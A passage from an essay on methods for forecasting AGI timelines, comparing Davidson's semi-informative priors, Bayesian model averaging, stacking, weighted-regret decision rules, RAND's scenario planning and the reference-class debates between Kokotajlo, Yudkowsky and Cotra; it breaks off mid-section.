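Past a certain point, more initial optimism leads to a lower forecast. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy if it was possible at all should by now strongly suspect that it isn't possible. With Laplace's rule the effect is extreme. The failure formula puts the weight on impossibility at 94% and the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1.1%. (Davidson, replying to a comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, gives 92% and 1.6%, which makes the same point.)

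Davidson finds such large moves toward impossibility implausible. He treats them as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20, and as weak evidence against those between 1/100 and 1/20. He is again judging an input by whether its result seems reasonable. The argument is also weaker than the table suggests, because the table allows only two possibilities. Suppose the forecaster puts 20% on impossibility, 40% on 1/10 and 40% on 1/1000. The weight on impossibility then rises to only 32%, not 67%, because the failures are almost as likely under the 1/1000 rule as under impossibility. How much the failures support impossibility therefore depends on which other explanations the forecaster includes.

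### When no model on the list is true

Davidson's method is a case of Bayesian model averaging, a standard way for statisticians to forecast with several models at once. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write the combined forecast of a quantity Δ, given data y and models M₁ to M_K, as

p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) p(Mₖ | y).

Formal model averaging weights each model's forecast by p(Mₖ | y), the probability that the model is true given the data. That probability is proportional to the model's initial weight times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the model's unknown quantities. In Davidson's version, the data are the failures, the unknown quantity is the chance of success per trial, and the marginal likelihood is f. The combined forecast is a weighted arithmetic mean,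 so accepting this approach also means accepting that pooling rule.

Bayesian model averaging gives the best forecasts on average if the initial probabilities are correct and one of the models is true. Statisticians call a problem "M-closed" if the true model is on the list of models being averaged, "M-complete" if it isn't on the list but people could in principle work with it, and "M-open" if it isn't on the list and nobody can write it down. Yao and colleagues point out that in M-complete and M-open problems, as data accumulate, the method eventually puts all the weight on the single model closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better.

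To see how this goes wrong, suppose a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a 40% chance and another gives it 70%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the data favor the first model by a factor of about 794. A forecaster who started with equal weights on the two models would now be almost certain that the chance of heads is 40%. Yet putting two-thirds of the weight on the first model and one-third on the second would have given exactly 50%.

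The arrival of AGI is an M-open problem, meaning that no one can write down the true process that leads to it. Davidson regards his assumption of a constant chance per trial as unrealistic. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide went further and denied that a "first trial" at building AGI has any sensible probability. Changing the weights can't answer that objection, because every rule in the mixture that allows AGI has a first-trial probability.

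Davidson answers the general worry by arguing that the exact form of the model has little effect on forecasts for the next few decades. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his usual rule gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, while never lowering the estimate after failures gives 5.2%. He suspects that any reasonable alternative would change the answer by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same view of how hard AGI is, though he admits this argument isn't watertight. I find it fairly convincing for errors in the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't help if the view of how hard AGI is came from the wrong reference class.

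Collapse onto one model is also a long way off for AGI, because it takes a lot of data. With 10% on impossibility and 90% on a rule at 1/300, even a thousand failures would raise the weight on impossibility to only 33%. For now the problem is instead that the weights barely move from where the forecaster set them.

A model's weight can also depend too heavily on the priors chosen for its parameters. Yao and colleagues describe a model with a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1, and a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Changing the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 would hardly affect the model's estimates, since all three priors are nearly flat over the relevant range. But it would divide the model's weight by roughly 10 or 100, and that can change which model gets the most weight.

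### Stacking and larger models

For M-open problems, Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking. Instead of asking which model is true, the forecaster asks which mixture would have predicted best. They leave out one observation, fit each model to the others, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing one. After doing this for every observation, they choose the weights that maximize

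(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ),

where yᵢ is the missing observation and y₋ᵢ is all the others. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 100%. For the coin, stacking gives the weights of two-thirds and one-third, because it scores the mixture as a whole. On the basis of simulations and real data, Yao and colleagues recommend it over Bayesian model averaging.

Stacking also has a partial Bayesian justification. According to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016), stacking with enough data gives the forecast that a Bayesian would choose in M-complete problems. The proof doesn't extend to M-open problems, because they have no true model to define what the forecasts should converge to. Stacking may still work well there, but the evidence for that is its success in practice.

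Stacking would fail badly on the history of AI. Every observation is a year without AGI, so the best mixture is always the one that gives failure the highest probability. If impossibility is on the list, stacking gives it 100% of the weight. If the list has only the three rules from the first table, stacking puts all the weight on 1/1000. Bayesian model averaging is more cautious with the same data and leaves 36% on 1/100. Stacking needs a record with both successes and failures, which for AGI would have to come from other projects.

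Where possible, Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the separate models as special cases. They call this continuous model expansion, and note that it can take a lot of thought and computation. A simple version is easy for Davidson's rules. The forecaster can allow every value of N between 10 and 1,000, instead of only 10, 100 and 1,000, and spread the initial weight evenly on a logarithmic scale. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 6.8%, compared with 5.4% for the three separate values.

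This removes the arbitrary gaps between the rules, but the forecaster still has to choose where the range ends. If it extends to 10,000, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 3.9%. Sixty-four failures can't rule out the very slow values, so the answer depends heavily on whether the forecaster included them at the start.

A hierarchical model could replace this guess with evidence. The forecaster would treat AGI as one of many ambitious projects, each with its own yearly chance of success, and assume these chances come from a common distribution. The forecaster could then estimate that distribution from the record of the other projects, including how much weight to put on very low chances. If the projects fell into groups, such as computing goals and medical goals, the model could also estimate how much the groups differ. The estimate for a group with few members would draw partly on data from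 the other groups, which would reduce the need to choose between a narrow class with little data and a broad one with plenty.

This seems to me the most promising formal method for reference classes, but nobody has the data for it. Davidson suggests two collections that would help. One is a list of goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI, with a record of how many the fields achieved. The other is a list of technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, which would show whether his method would have made well-calibrated forecasts. Even with such lists, someone would have to decide whether AGI belongs with these projects or with, say, the transitions to farming and industry. A hierarchical model can compare groups within a collection, but it can't show from the collection alone that AGI belongs in it.

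### What remains in dispute

In Davidson's final mixture, the hyperprior mostly covers different ways of counting trials. He had already used judgment to turn his four reference classes into one central estimate of 1/300, so the formal update never compares the classes with each other.

Formal model averaging could use the record of failures to reweight the reference classes. Suppose a forecaster gives equal initial weights to 1/50 (the optimistic estimate for past goals of scientific fields), 1/170 (mathematical conjectures) and 1/300 (the conservative estimate for past goals). After 64 failures, the weights become 22%, 37% and 42% respectively, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.7% to 6.8%. The record favors the slower classes, but too weakly to settle an argument between people who prefer different ones.

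The 64 failures count heavily against a much faster rule, such as 1/10, but do little to favor a slower rule over 1/300. They had a probability of 82% under the 1/300 rule, so they can favor a slower rule by a factor of at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2. They favor 1/1000 over 1/100 by a factor of about 1.5. Even an endless run of failures would raise that factor only to about 10, because the estimated yearly chance under both rules eventually depends almost entirely on the number of failures.

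Two forecasters can agree that AGI follows one of these last two rules and still weight the rules differently. Before seeing any failures, the first puts 80% on 1/100 and 20% on 1/1000, and the second does the reverse. If they kept those weights fixed, they would give 7.4% and 3.0% for AGI by 2036. After updating by Bayes' rule, they give 6.9% and 2.5%, which is almost as far apart as before. The first forecaster's odds on 1/100 are still 16 times the second's, and no evidence will change that ratio as long as they agree on how probable each rule makes the evidence.

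Each year without AGI also counts against the faster of two otherwise identical rules, while only the arrival of AGI could count in its favor, too late for the forecast to be useful. Evidence about what AI systems can do might support a fast rule earlier, but Davidson deliberately leaves it out. The growth models and the trend in task length can't be included in the mixture until someone converts them into probabilities of AGI for each year, and that step is disputed.

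The best defence of the hyperprior is that it limits how much some disagreements matter. Someone who in 1956 put 90% on Laplace's rule and 10% on 1/300 would give an 18% chance of AGI by 2036 if the weights stayed fixed, but 6.5% if they were updated. Someone who started with equal weights would give 4.5% after updating. The updated forecasts are close because the failure to build AGI since 1956 counts heavily against Laplace's rule. Davidson finds a similar pattern in most of his examples with an early start date. Updating brings forecasts above 10% down to between 5% and 10%, and hardly changes those below 5%. One exception is equal weights on 1/2 and 1/1000, for which the chance falls from 10.6% to 1.8%.

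The hyperprior is good at eliminating overconfident rules, but it helps little in choosing between cautious ones, which is where most of the serious disagreement about reference classes lies.

A hyperprior also forces people to write down their assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* criticizes Karnofsky for not explaining how he got his forecasts from the sources he listed, and suggests stating the weight he gave to each. A hyperprior would have required him to state those weights. Davidson provides an interactive tool in which readers can enter their own inputs, so two people who get different answers can change one input at a time until they find the source of the difference. The two forecasters above would quickly discover that they disagree only about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956, and could then look for evidence about that.

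Stating the weights doesn't make them well founded, though, and a reader can't tell from a final figure of 8% whether they came from data or from a guess. For this reason, Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to combining the rules into a single probability.

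## The case for keeping a range of probabilities

Halpern considered Davidson's report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, and thought its single estimate was probably as reasonable as any other, but he objected to producing a single estimate at all. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance, but so does someone who knows nothing about the coin, and you can't tell from the 50% figure how much either person knows. A hyperprior includes some doubt about which rule is right, but Halpern argued that averaging the rules into one probability loses information about how little confidence the answer deserves.

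A Bayesian can reply that the difference reappears as soon as evidence arrives. After one toss that lands heads, someone who knows the coin is fair stays at 50%, while someone applying Laplace's rule to a coin of unknown bias moves to 67%. That helps only if there is time to wait for more tosses, because a person who has to bet now and maximizes expected value will treat the two coins alike.

Halpern thought the biggest gap in Davidson's work was that it didn't ask what anyone should do with the estimate. He also expected that ten smart people would think of relevant factors Davidson had missed, such as a government turning against AI research. Davidson accepted that averaging suits only people who plan to maximize expected utility. He replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would mean listing possible actions and valuing each one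 for different arrival dates.

### A range and a broad distribution

Keeping a range of probabilities is different from having one very spread-out forecast, which still gives a single probability for any period. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends a spread-out forecast in *Broad Timelines* (2026). His own is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and gives about a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives within five years.

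Someone who keeps a range holds several probability distributions without choosing between them. Philosophers call such probabilities imprecise. Davidson's preferred first-trial probabilities range from 1/1000 to 1/100. If 2026 ends without AGI, the lowest gives a 0.9% chance of AGI by 2036 and a median arrival date of 3095, and the highest gives 5.6% and 2195.

The case for keeping a range is strongest when a forecaster can give reasons for 1/100 and reasons for 1/300 but can't say which are better. If they chose 1/200, they would be claiming more precision than they have, with no track record on AGI dates to justify it. A forecaster who keeps a range can still reject some numbers. They might have good grounds for dismissing Laplace's rule but none for preferring 1/200 to 1/250.

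### Minimizing weighted regret

Halpern's preferred alternative is a decision rule that works with a set of probability distributions. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, introduce it with the example of a delivery robot that falls down stairs and breaks either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can carry on, go back for more, or stop and check. If it gives the two possibilities equal chances, checking has the highest expected value. Raising the chance of ten broken cupcakes to 51% makes going back the best choice, and raising the chance of one to 51% makes carrying on the best. The robot has no evidence to justify choosing 50% over 51%, so its decision depends on an arbitrary number.

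The regret of an option, in a given outcome, is how much worse it does than the best available option would have done in that outcome:

regret(f, s) = max over g of u(g, s) − u(f, s),

where u(f, s) is the value of option f in outcome s. Each distribution gives every option an expected regret. Halpern and Leung also give each distribution a weight, with the largest weight set to 1. To apply their rule, a person multiplies each expected regret by the weight of its distribution, takes the largest result for each option, and chooses the option for which this largest result is smallest.

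Suppose one reference class gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, another gives 20%, and both have a weight of 1. A government agency can spend $10 million now on preparing for AGI, or it can wait. If AGI arrives and the agency has not prepared, the damage will cost $70 million. Preparing would prevent all of it.

| Millions of dollars | Prepare | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if AGI arrives by 2036 | 10 | 70 |
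| Cost if it does not | 10 | 0 |
| Regret if AGI arrives by 2036 | 0 | 60 |
| Regret if it does not | 10 | 0 |
| Expected regret at 1% | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected regret at 20% | 8 | 12 |
| **Largest expected regret** | 9.9 | 12 |
| **Expected cost at the average, 10.5%** | 10 | 7.35 |

On the average probability, the agency should wait, because the expected cost of waiting is $7.35 million and preparing costs $10 million. On the regret rule, it should prepare, because the regret from preparing is $9.9 million and the regret from waiting is $12 million. The results conflict because the regret rule does not average the probabilities. With a single probability, the option with the least expected regret always has the highest expected value.

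Davidson worked through a similar example in his reply to Halpern. AGI was near under only one of five equally weighted views, but safety research looked valuable enough under that view that the regret rule led to investing. Using the average led to not investing.

The regret rule is closer to using a single probability than it seems. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 1 in 7, or 14.3%. In a choice between two options like these, the regret rule with equal weights gives the same answer as a single probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.99), or 16.8%. That figure is always closer to 50% than the average is. If the reference classes gave 80% and 99%, it would be 83%, compared with an average of 89.5%. An agency that wants to be cautious could reasonably ask why it should choose this particular form of caution.

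### What the weights do

People can also use a set of distributions without weights, but then they learn poorly from evidence. For example, after 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI over the next 16 years, while a rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 4.2%. If the agency updates each rule separately and ignores how badly Laplace's rule predicted the 64 failures, it will treat the 20% as seriously as the 4.2%, and under the regret rule it should prepare.

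Halpern and Leung would have the agency update the weights as with a hyperprior, but rescale them so that the largest is 1. If both rules start with a weight of 1, the weight on Laplace's rule falls to about 0.02, and the agency waits.

As evidence accumulates, the weights on all but the most accurate distributions fall toward zero, and the regret rule comes to agree with maximizing expected utility. Halpern and Leung claim this attractive feature only when the observations come from a stable source, such as repeated tosses of the same coin. AI research has grown far too quickly for calendar years to be treated as such tosses. Years without AGI also do little to distinguish slow classes from slower ones, so the agency would act for decades on weights close to its initial ones.

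The regret rule has an advantage over averaging for weighing reference classes. Splitting one class into two near-identical ones shifts the average but not the largest regret, which depends only on the worst class.

The oddest feature of the regret rule is that adding an option can change how the others rank. Suppose someone offers the agency a contract that earns $20 million if AGI has not arrived by 2036. If AGI has arrived, the agency loses $200 million on top of the $70 million in damage. The contract is the worst option both by expected value and by the regret rule. But it raises the best available result without AGI to a $20 million gain, which increases the regret of every other option in that outcome. The largest expected regret becomes $29.7 million for preparing and $28 million for waiting, so an agency following the rule turns down the contract but switches from preparing to waiting.

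Halpern and Leung show the same effect with their robot and accept it as part of the rule, but they prove that options that would not be strictly best in any outcome make no difference. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) also allows people to measure regret against one list of options while choosing from another. The agency could therefore fix in advance the list it measures regret against. It would still have to decide which options belong on that list, much as forecasters have to decide which reference classes to include.

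### Planning for scenarios

Few governments will calculate weighted regrets, but they could follow the less formal advice in the 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which is to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not to optimize around a point estimate. Sarma and colleagues want officials to prepare for an early arrival of AGI the way defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They define AGI somewhat more loosely than it is defined here, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across many domains.

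(Language models wrote most of RAND's text. The researchers supplied outlines, checked the drafts and corrected errors that included references to papers that didn't exist. They take responsibility for what remains. The advice is a judgment about policy that readers can assess for themselves, so its origin matters less here than it would for a new measurement.)

RAND separates actions that make sense for almost any AGI arrival date from actions that depend on the timing. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense mainly if it is not. Officials who choose actions that depend on the timing should say which dates they are assuming and decide what would make them reconsider. One trigger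 RAND suggests is AI that completes multi-week software projects on its own.

Looking for actions that work across scenarios can remove the conflict between decision rules. Suppose the agency finds a smaller plan that costs $3 million and prevents half the damage. At the average probability, its expected cost is $6.7 million, lower than that of waiting or the full plan. Its largest expected regret, $8 million, is also the lowest of the three. Both rules favor the smaller plan, so the agency can choose it without deciding whether to average the probabilities.

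Such a plan won't always exist, though, and RAND's own discussion shows how hard the remaining decisions are. It reports the common argument that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early, and the objection that this argument could justify almost any precaution. Money spent on an unlikely scenario can't go to present problems, and premature rules can burden small companies and discourage useful research. Telling planners to prepare for "plausible" scenarios doesn't settle how much to spend on each, and deciding what is plausible already requires a rough judgment of probability. The triggers have a similar weakness. RAND wants them to be concrete, but also warns against letting indicators set off a response automatically, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones without policy changing much.

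### Whether a range can guide action

A range can easily become too wide to be useful. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, criticizes people who respond to a total lack of evidence by adopting the full range from 0% to 100%. Someone who did this for AGI arriving next week could not say that it was less likely than a coin landing heads. They might also never learn from evidence, because a range that wide can include views held too firmly for any number of failures to change. The best reply is that these problems are a reason to avoid extreme ranges. The project classes, for example, give a range of 0.3% to 7.8% for AGI by 2036, which is wide but still excludes most probabilities.

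Choosing the ends of the range takes the same kind of judgment as choosing the weights in an average, and it can affect the decision more. In the agency's decision, lowering the higher class from 20% to 15% reduces the largest regret from waiting to 9, and the agency stops preparing. Adding ten more classes between the two ends would not affect the result. So a forecaster who wants a particular answer can get it by including or excluding one extreme class. Weights reduce this problem because a doubtful class can stay in with a weight of 0.3, but someone still has to choose that weight. Keeping a range acknowledges the reference class problem but does not solve it.

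Ranges can also encourage wishful thinking. Ord worries that ministers who hear that the date is uncertain will assume whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who is told the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting and plans as if it won't. His warning is about broad forecasts, but it applies at least as much to a range, which doesn't show how likely the inconvenient dates are.

A philosophical objection is that imprecise probabilities are irrational. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, uses a series of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. As an illustration, suppose someone's range for AGI by 2036 is 1% to 20%. One bet wins $90 if AGI arrives and loses $5 if it doesn't. Another loses $85 if AGI arrives and wins $10 if it doesn't. The first bet has a negative expected value at 1%, and the second has one at 20%. A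 person who accepts only bets with a positive expected value across the whole range will refuse both, although taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

This is a serious problem for the policy of acting only when every class agrees. The regret rule avoids it in this case because, with equal weights and each bet considered separately, it accepts the first bet and refuses the second. The drawback is that its choices match those of someone with a single probability of 16.8%, which somewhat supports Elga's view that rational choices look as if they came from one number.

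Many practical decisions seem to call for a single probability. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, he expects a new book to keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If the chance were anywhere from 1% to 50%, the book would keep between 50% and 99% of that value. An author could still choose the book over a project half as valuable without settling on a figure, provided the other project didn't gain from an early arrival. If that project were 70% as valuable, the author would need a more precise probability to choose between them.

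It is worth working out the probability at which the decision would change before trying to narrow a range. The agency should prepare if the chance of AGI by 2036 is above 14.3%. If it trusts only the project classes, all of its estimates are below that, and it can wait without deciding how to weigh them. If it also takes seriously an extrapolation that gives 50%, its range includes the threshold, and it has to decide how much weight to give that extrapolation.

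## The case against using reference classes for AGI

Averages, ranges and decision rules all start from the numbers that reference classes give. If those numbers have nothing to do with AGI, no way of combining them will produce a useful forecast.

The best reason to doubt reference-class forecasts of AGI is that they use so little information about AGI. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that Davidson's prior should apply equally well to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If serious work on all of these had begun in 1956, Davidson's central settings would give each the same 4.2% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. Anyone who knows a little about brain scanners and aging would want to give them different chances, but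 the method doesn't use that knowledge.

Davidson acknowledges a related weakness. Because he defines his classes with vague words such as "ambitious" and "serious", he might choose the same first-trial probability even if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet. The forecast depends mostly on those classes, so it has little support if they are poor.

### When a reference class is only an analogy

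Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether a forecast counts as an outside view in a comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). If the new case differs from the members of the reference class more than those members differ from one another, the forecaster is making an analogy and shouldn't call it an outside view.

An analogy can still be useful. Kokotajlo describes analogies as reference classes held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. But a forecaster can't simply take a probability from one. If nine of a student's last ten essays were late, and nothing sets the next one apart, it will probably be late too. That rate no longer applies directly if the student's next piece of work is a novel, because the forecaster knows it differs from the earlier essays.

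A class passes the test easily if it is mixed enough. Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including wild ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. These differ so much from one another that AGI hardly stands out among them, but for the same reason they provide very little guidance about its date. A forecaster can therefore use the test to reject a class, but not to show that a class is informative.

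### What the studies of planning tested

Yudkowsky also argued that the experiments favoring the outside view don't support its use for AGI, because the new case in those experiments came from the same population as the old ones. This was true of the studies of students' essays and Christmas shopping.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the forecast in about nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

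These projects were much less alike than one student's essays. Even among the railways, overruns had a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. But the forecasts had not become more accurate over about 70 years, so past overruns were a useful guide to later ones. If planners had added 45% to every railway budget, their typical error (the root mean square) would have fallen from about 59% of the original budget to 38%. This calculation overstates the improvement because it uses the same projects to set and test the correction, but the improvement is still large. A useful class therefore doesn't have to be as uniform as Yudkowsky suggests.

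A better reason to doubt that these results carry over to AGI is that in all three cases, people used the past record to correct an existing estimate for a task they knew how to do. A railway planner begins with a route, a design and a budget. Nobody has an equivalent budget for AGI, so Davidson's classes have to supply the whole forecast instead of a correction to one.

Forecasting tournaments provide some broader support for using reference classes. In the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters reported which principles from their training they had used. Comparison with similar cases was the only principle associated with significantly better forecasts. This may be partly because questions with an obvious comparison are easier. Most of the questions also concerned events less than a year away.

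### The test applied to past technologies

The class that Davidson trusts most consists of technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. All 11 of his examples succeeded.

| Feature | Past technologies in the class | AGI | Does AGI stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized effort | A serious field tried to build each one | AI researchers have pursued it since 1956 | No |
| Subject | Varied, since Davidson has in mind areas from medicine to transport and energy | Computing | No |
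| Feasibility | Success proved it | Most experts expect it to be feasible | Somewhat |
| Outcome | All succeeded | Still unknown | Yes |
| Range of tasks | None could do nearly all cognitive work | It could, by definition | Yes |
| Role in research | None could replace the researchers | It could do most of their work | Yes |

On a strict reading, AGI fails the test, and Davidson's estimate from this class is an analogy. But the features that set AGI apart don't all affect its date in the same direction. AGI must do nearly every cognitive task, so it could take longer than the other members of the class. Systems that approach AGI could do part of the research themselves, which might make it arrive sooner. We also don't know whether the effort to build AGI will succeed, which is a reason to allow for failed projects, as Davidson does when he lowers his estimate to 1/300.

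Failing the test is therefore a reason to be less confident in the estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate should be higher or lower. Davidson already thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. If 2026 ends without AGI, first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/900 give chances of AGI by 2036 of 5.6% and 1.0%, respectively. Someone who considers the reference class nearly worthless would need a wider range.

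The forecaster also has to decide which features to put in the table. AGI would look like an ordinary member of the class if the last three rows were left out, and it might look unlike anything else in history if ten more rows about software were added. Yudkowsky's test compares overall similarity, so anyone using it must first decide which similarities matter for timing, which is most of the original problem.

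### Kokotajlo's objection to the "outside view"

Kokotajlo thought people had begun to use "outside view" for many unrelated ways of reasoning, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved reference classes. His post lists Cotra's biological anchors model both among the things people call outside views and among the things they call inside views.

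He objected that the other methods were gaining undeserved credibility from their association with reference classes. Studies had shown that people plan better when they look at similar past cases, but not that they forecast better when they distrust claims that sound like science fiction. Yet someone who said AGI was unlikely "on the outside view" could imply that the same research supported both practices.

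Correcting for bias can mislead in the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks people who work on AI tend to expect AGI too soon, and so adds ten years to their own estimate. The forecaster chose the ten years by intuition and probably didn't look for biases in the other direction. In the planning studies, by contrast, the past record determined the size of the correction.

Kokotajlo also criticized people who gather some outside views, add inside views if they feel expert enough, and average them using intuitive weights. He said this was neither the lesson of the forecasting tournaments nor the advice of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped run the Good Judgment Project. According to Kokotajlo, Tetlock's forecasters break a question into parts, look for a base rate for each part, and adjust it cautiously for the details of the case. They then look for other perspectives, repeat the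 process, and combine the results.

A commenter thought Tetlock's method sounded much like the one Kokotajlo was criticizing. Tetlock's forecasters still have to combine several answers, although they use a base rate for something specific and everyone makes adjustments, not only experts. Kokotajlo's criticism counts against averaging vague impressions and calling the result scientific, but much less against forecasters who state their reference classes, explain the weights and show how different weights would change the answer.

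Kokotajlo's remedy was to stop saying "outside view" and name the method instead. He said he loved reference classes and did not recommend giving them up. In one of his sample sentences, the best classes make AGI look far away, and in another, no good class exists. Yudkowsky feared that people would call everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo replied that this would at least prompt others to ask which class they were using and why it was the best.

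### How people received the argument

A later reviewer on LessWrong agreed that the term could mislead but thought Kokotajlo's advice was too absolute. The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views useful and said that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet those concepts still have value. In the reviewer's experience, telling people to avoid the phrase tended to make conversations worse. A milder rule would be to think about what one means before using the phrase, and to ask others what they mean by it.

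Kokotajlo called the milder version very sensible but stood by the original. He thought the disagreement was about whether the advice helps in practice. Some people had told him that it did, and he suggested that a poll would be the ideal way to find out. Nobody seems to have run one, so the evidence on both sides is mostly personal experience.

Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth eras an "outside view" had made the argument sound better supported than it was, but kept using the terms, with "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. Used this way, "outside" describes the method without implying that it has a good record.

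### Reasoning from causes

The usual alternative to a reference class is a model of what would produce AGI. A forecaster might estimate how much computation AGI needs, how quickly companies are buying more, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the requirement. Unlike Davidson's prior, a model like this could predict very different dates for AGI and mind reading. People can also test its parts separately, for example by checking whether the price of computation fell as expected.

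Kokotajlo pointed out that people first landed on the Moon using detailed models, without a reference class of earlier landings. This shows that reasoning from causes can work in a completely new case. But the engineers had reliable laws of motion and could test their engines beforehand. There is no comparably reliable theory of how much computation AGI requires.

Someone who gives up reference classes and reasons only from causes still has to say how plausible AGI by 2036 was before they saw the evidence. Suppose recent progress is 330 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as it is otherwise. A person who starts at 0.3% should then move to about 50%, but a person who starts at 7.8% should move to about 97%.

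One reply to Yudkowsky is that similarity is a matter of degree. Even a prediction about Christmas shopping requires deciding whether to count the last ten years, all of adult life, or childhood too. That is a small judgment about which years are relevant, and the judgment for AGI is much larger. On this view, weaker similarity is a reason to trust the class less, but not to discard it at some cutoff.

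Davidson's method allows to some extent for doubts about a reference class. He suggests using more virtual successes if AGI closely resembles one class whose members are similarly difficult, and fewer if it has looser links to several classes that differ. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, lowering the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.25 reduces the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 4.2% to 2.7%. The estimate falls because trusting the class less gives the years of failure more weight. So this setting can't represent the view of someone who distrusts the class because they think AGI is close.

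Detailed forecasts also have a poor record. From 1987 to 2003, Tetlock collected predictions from experts, mostly about politics and economics. Many of the experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple algorithms. Those who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who drew on many smaller ones. Because these predictions were mostly judgments about politics, they are stronger evidence against forecasts based on persuasive stories than against calculations with measurable inputs.

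A commenter on Kokotajlo's post gave an example closer to AGI. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Nick Bostrom said in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s, and Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* described insect-level intelligence as a recent achievement. The comparison with computing power seemed to fit each time. The commenter thought people should have given more weight to how often others had formed the same impression.

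### Weights inside a causal model

Reasoning from causes can raise the weighting problem again, as Cotra's biological anchors model shows. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Cotra weighted her estimates of the computation required by judgment.

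| Basis for the computation required | Weight |
|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network trained on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| The same, with tasks lasting weeks or years | 15% |
| A network with about as much adjustable information as the human genome | 10% |
| All the computation in the evolution of animals | 10% |
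| None of these would be enough | 10% |

Like the weights on Davidson's classes, these weights depend on judgment. Someone has to decide whether training an AI is more like a childhood or more like evolution, and no record of past cases shows which comparison is better. The question is narrower here, because every row estimates the same quantity.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected using biological comparisons to forecast AGI, calling it a trick that never works. The computation that AI needs depends on how people build it, and he expected new methods to make comparisons with the brain irrelevant. On this view, a weighted average of biological anchors tells us very little about when AGI will arrive. He also thought, for separate reasons, that Cotra's dates were too late, though he gave few numbers of his own.

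Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's biological anchors model shows how hard it is to avoid reference classes. Part of his case was that earlier forecasts based on biology had failed, which puts her model in a class of unsuccessful predictions. Cotra could reply that her model was more careful, and they would then have to argue about whether it resembles the earlier forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) concludes that the weights on the anchors mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result. Averaging may have worked as intended, or the agreement may have been luck. The review also finds that the change of methods Yudkowsky expected had not yet happened, although his reasons for expecting AGI before 2050 look good so far.

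The larger error was in Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which she said was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was the OpenAI study of ImageNet that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Software for a standard set of optimization problems had improved slightly faster, and a review of six other areas suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a lower rate because she thought progress toward transformative AI might be slower than progress on narrow tests that researchers could target directly. Astral Codex Ten puts her figure at about 30% a year and the actual rate at about 200%.

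A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters:

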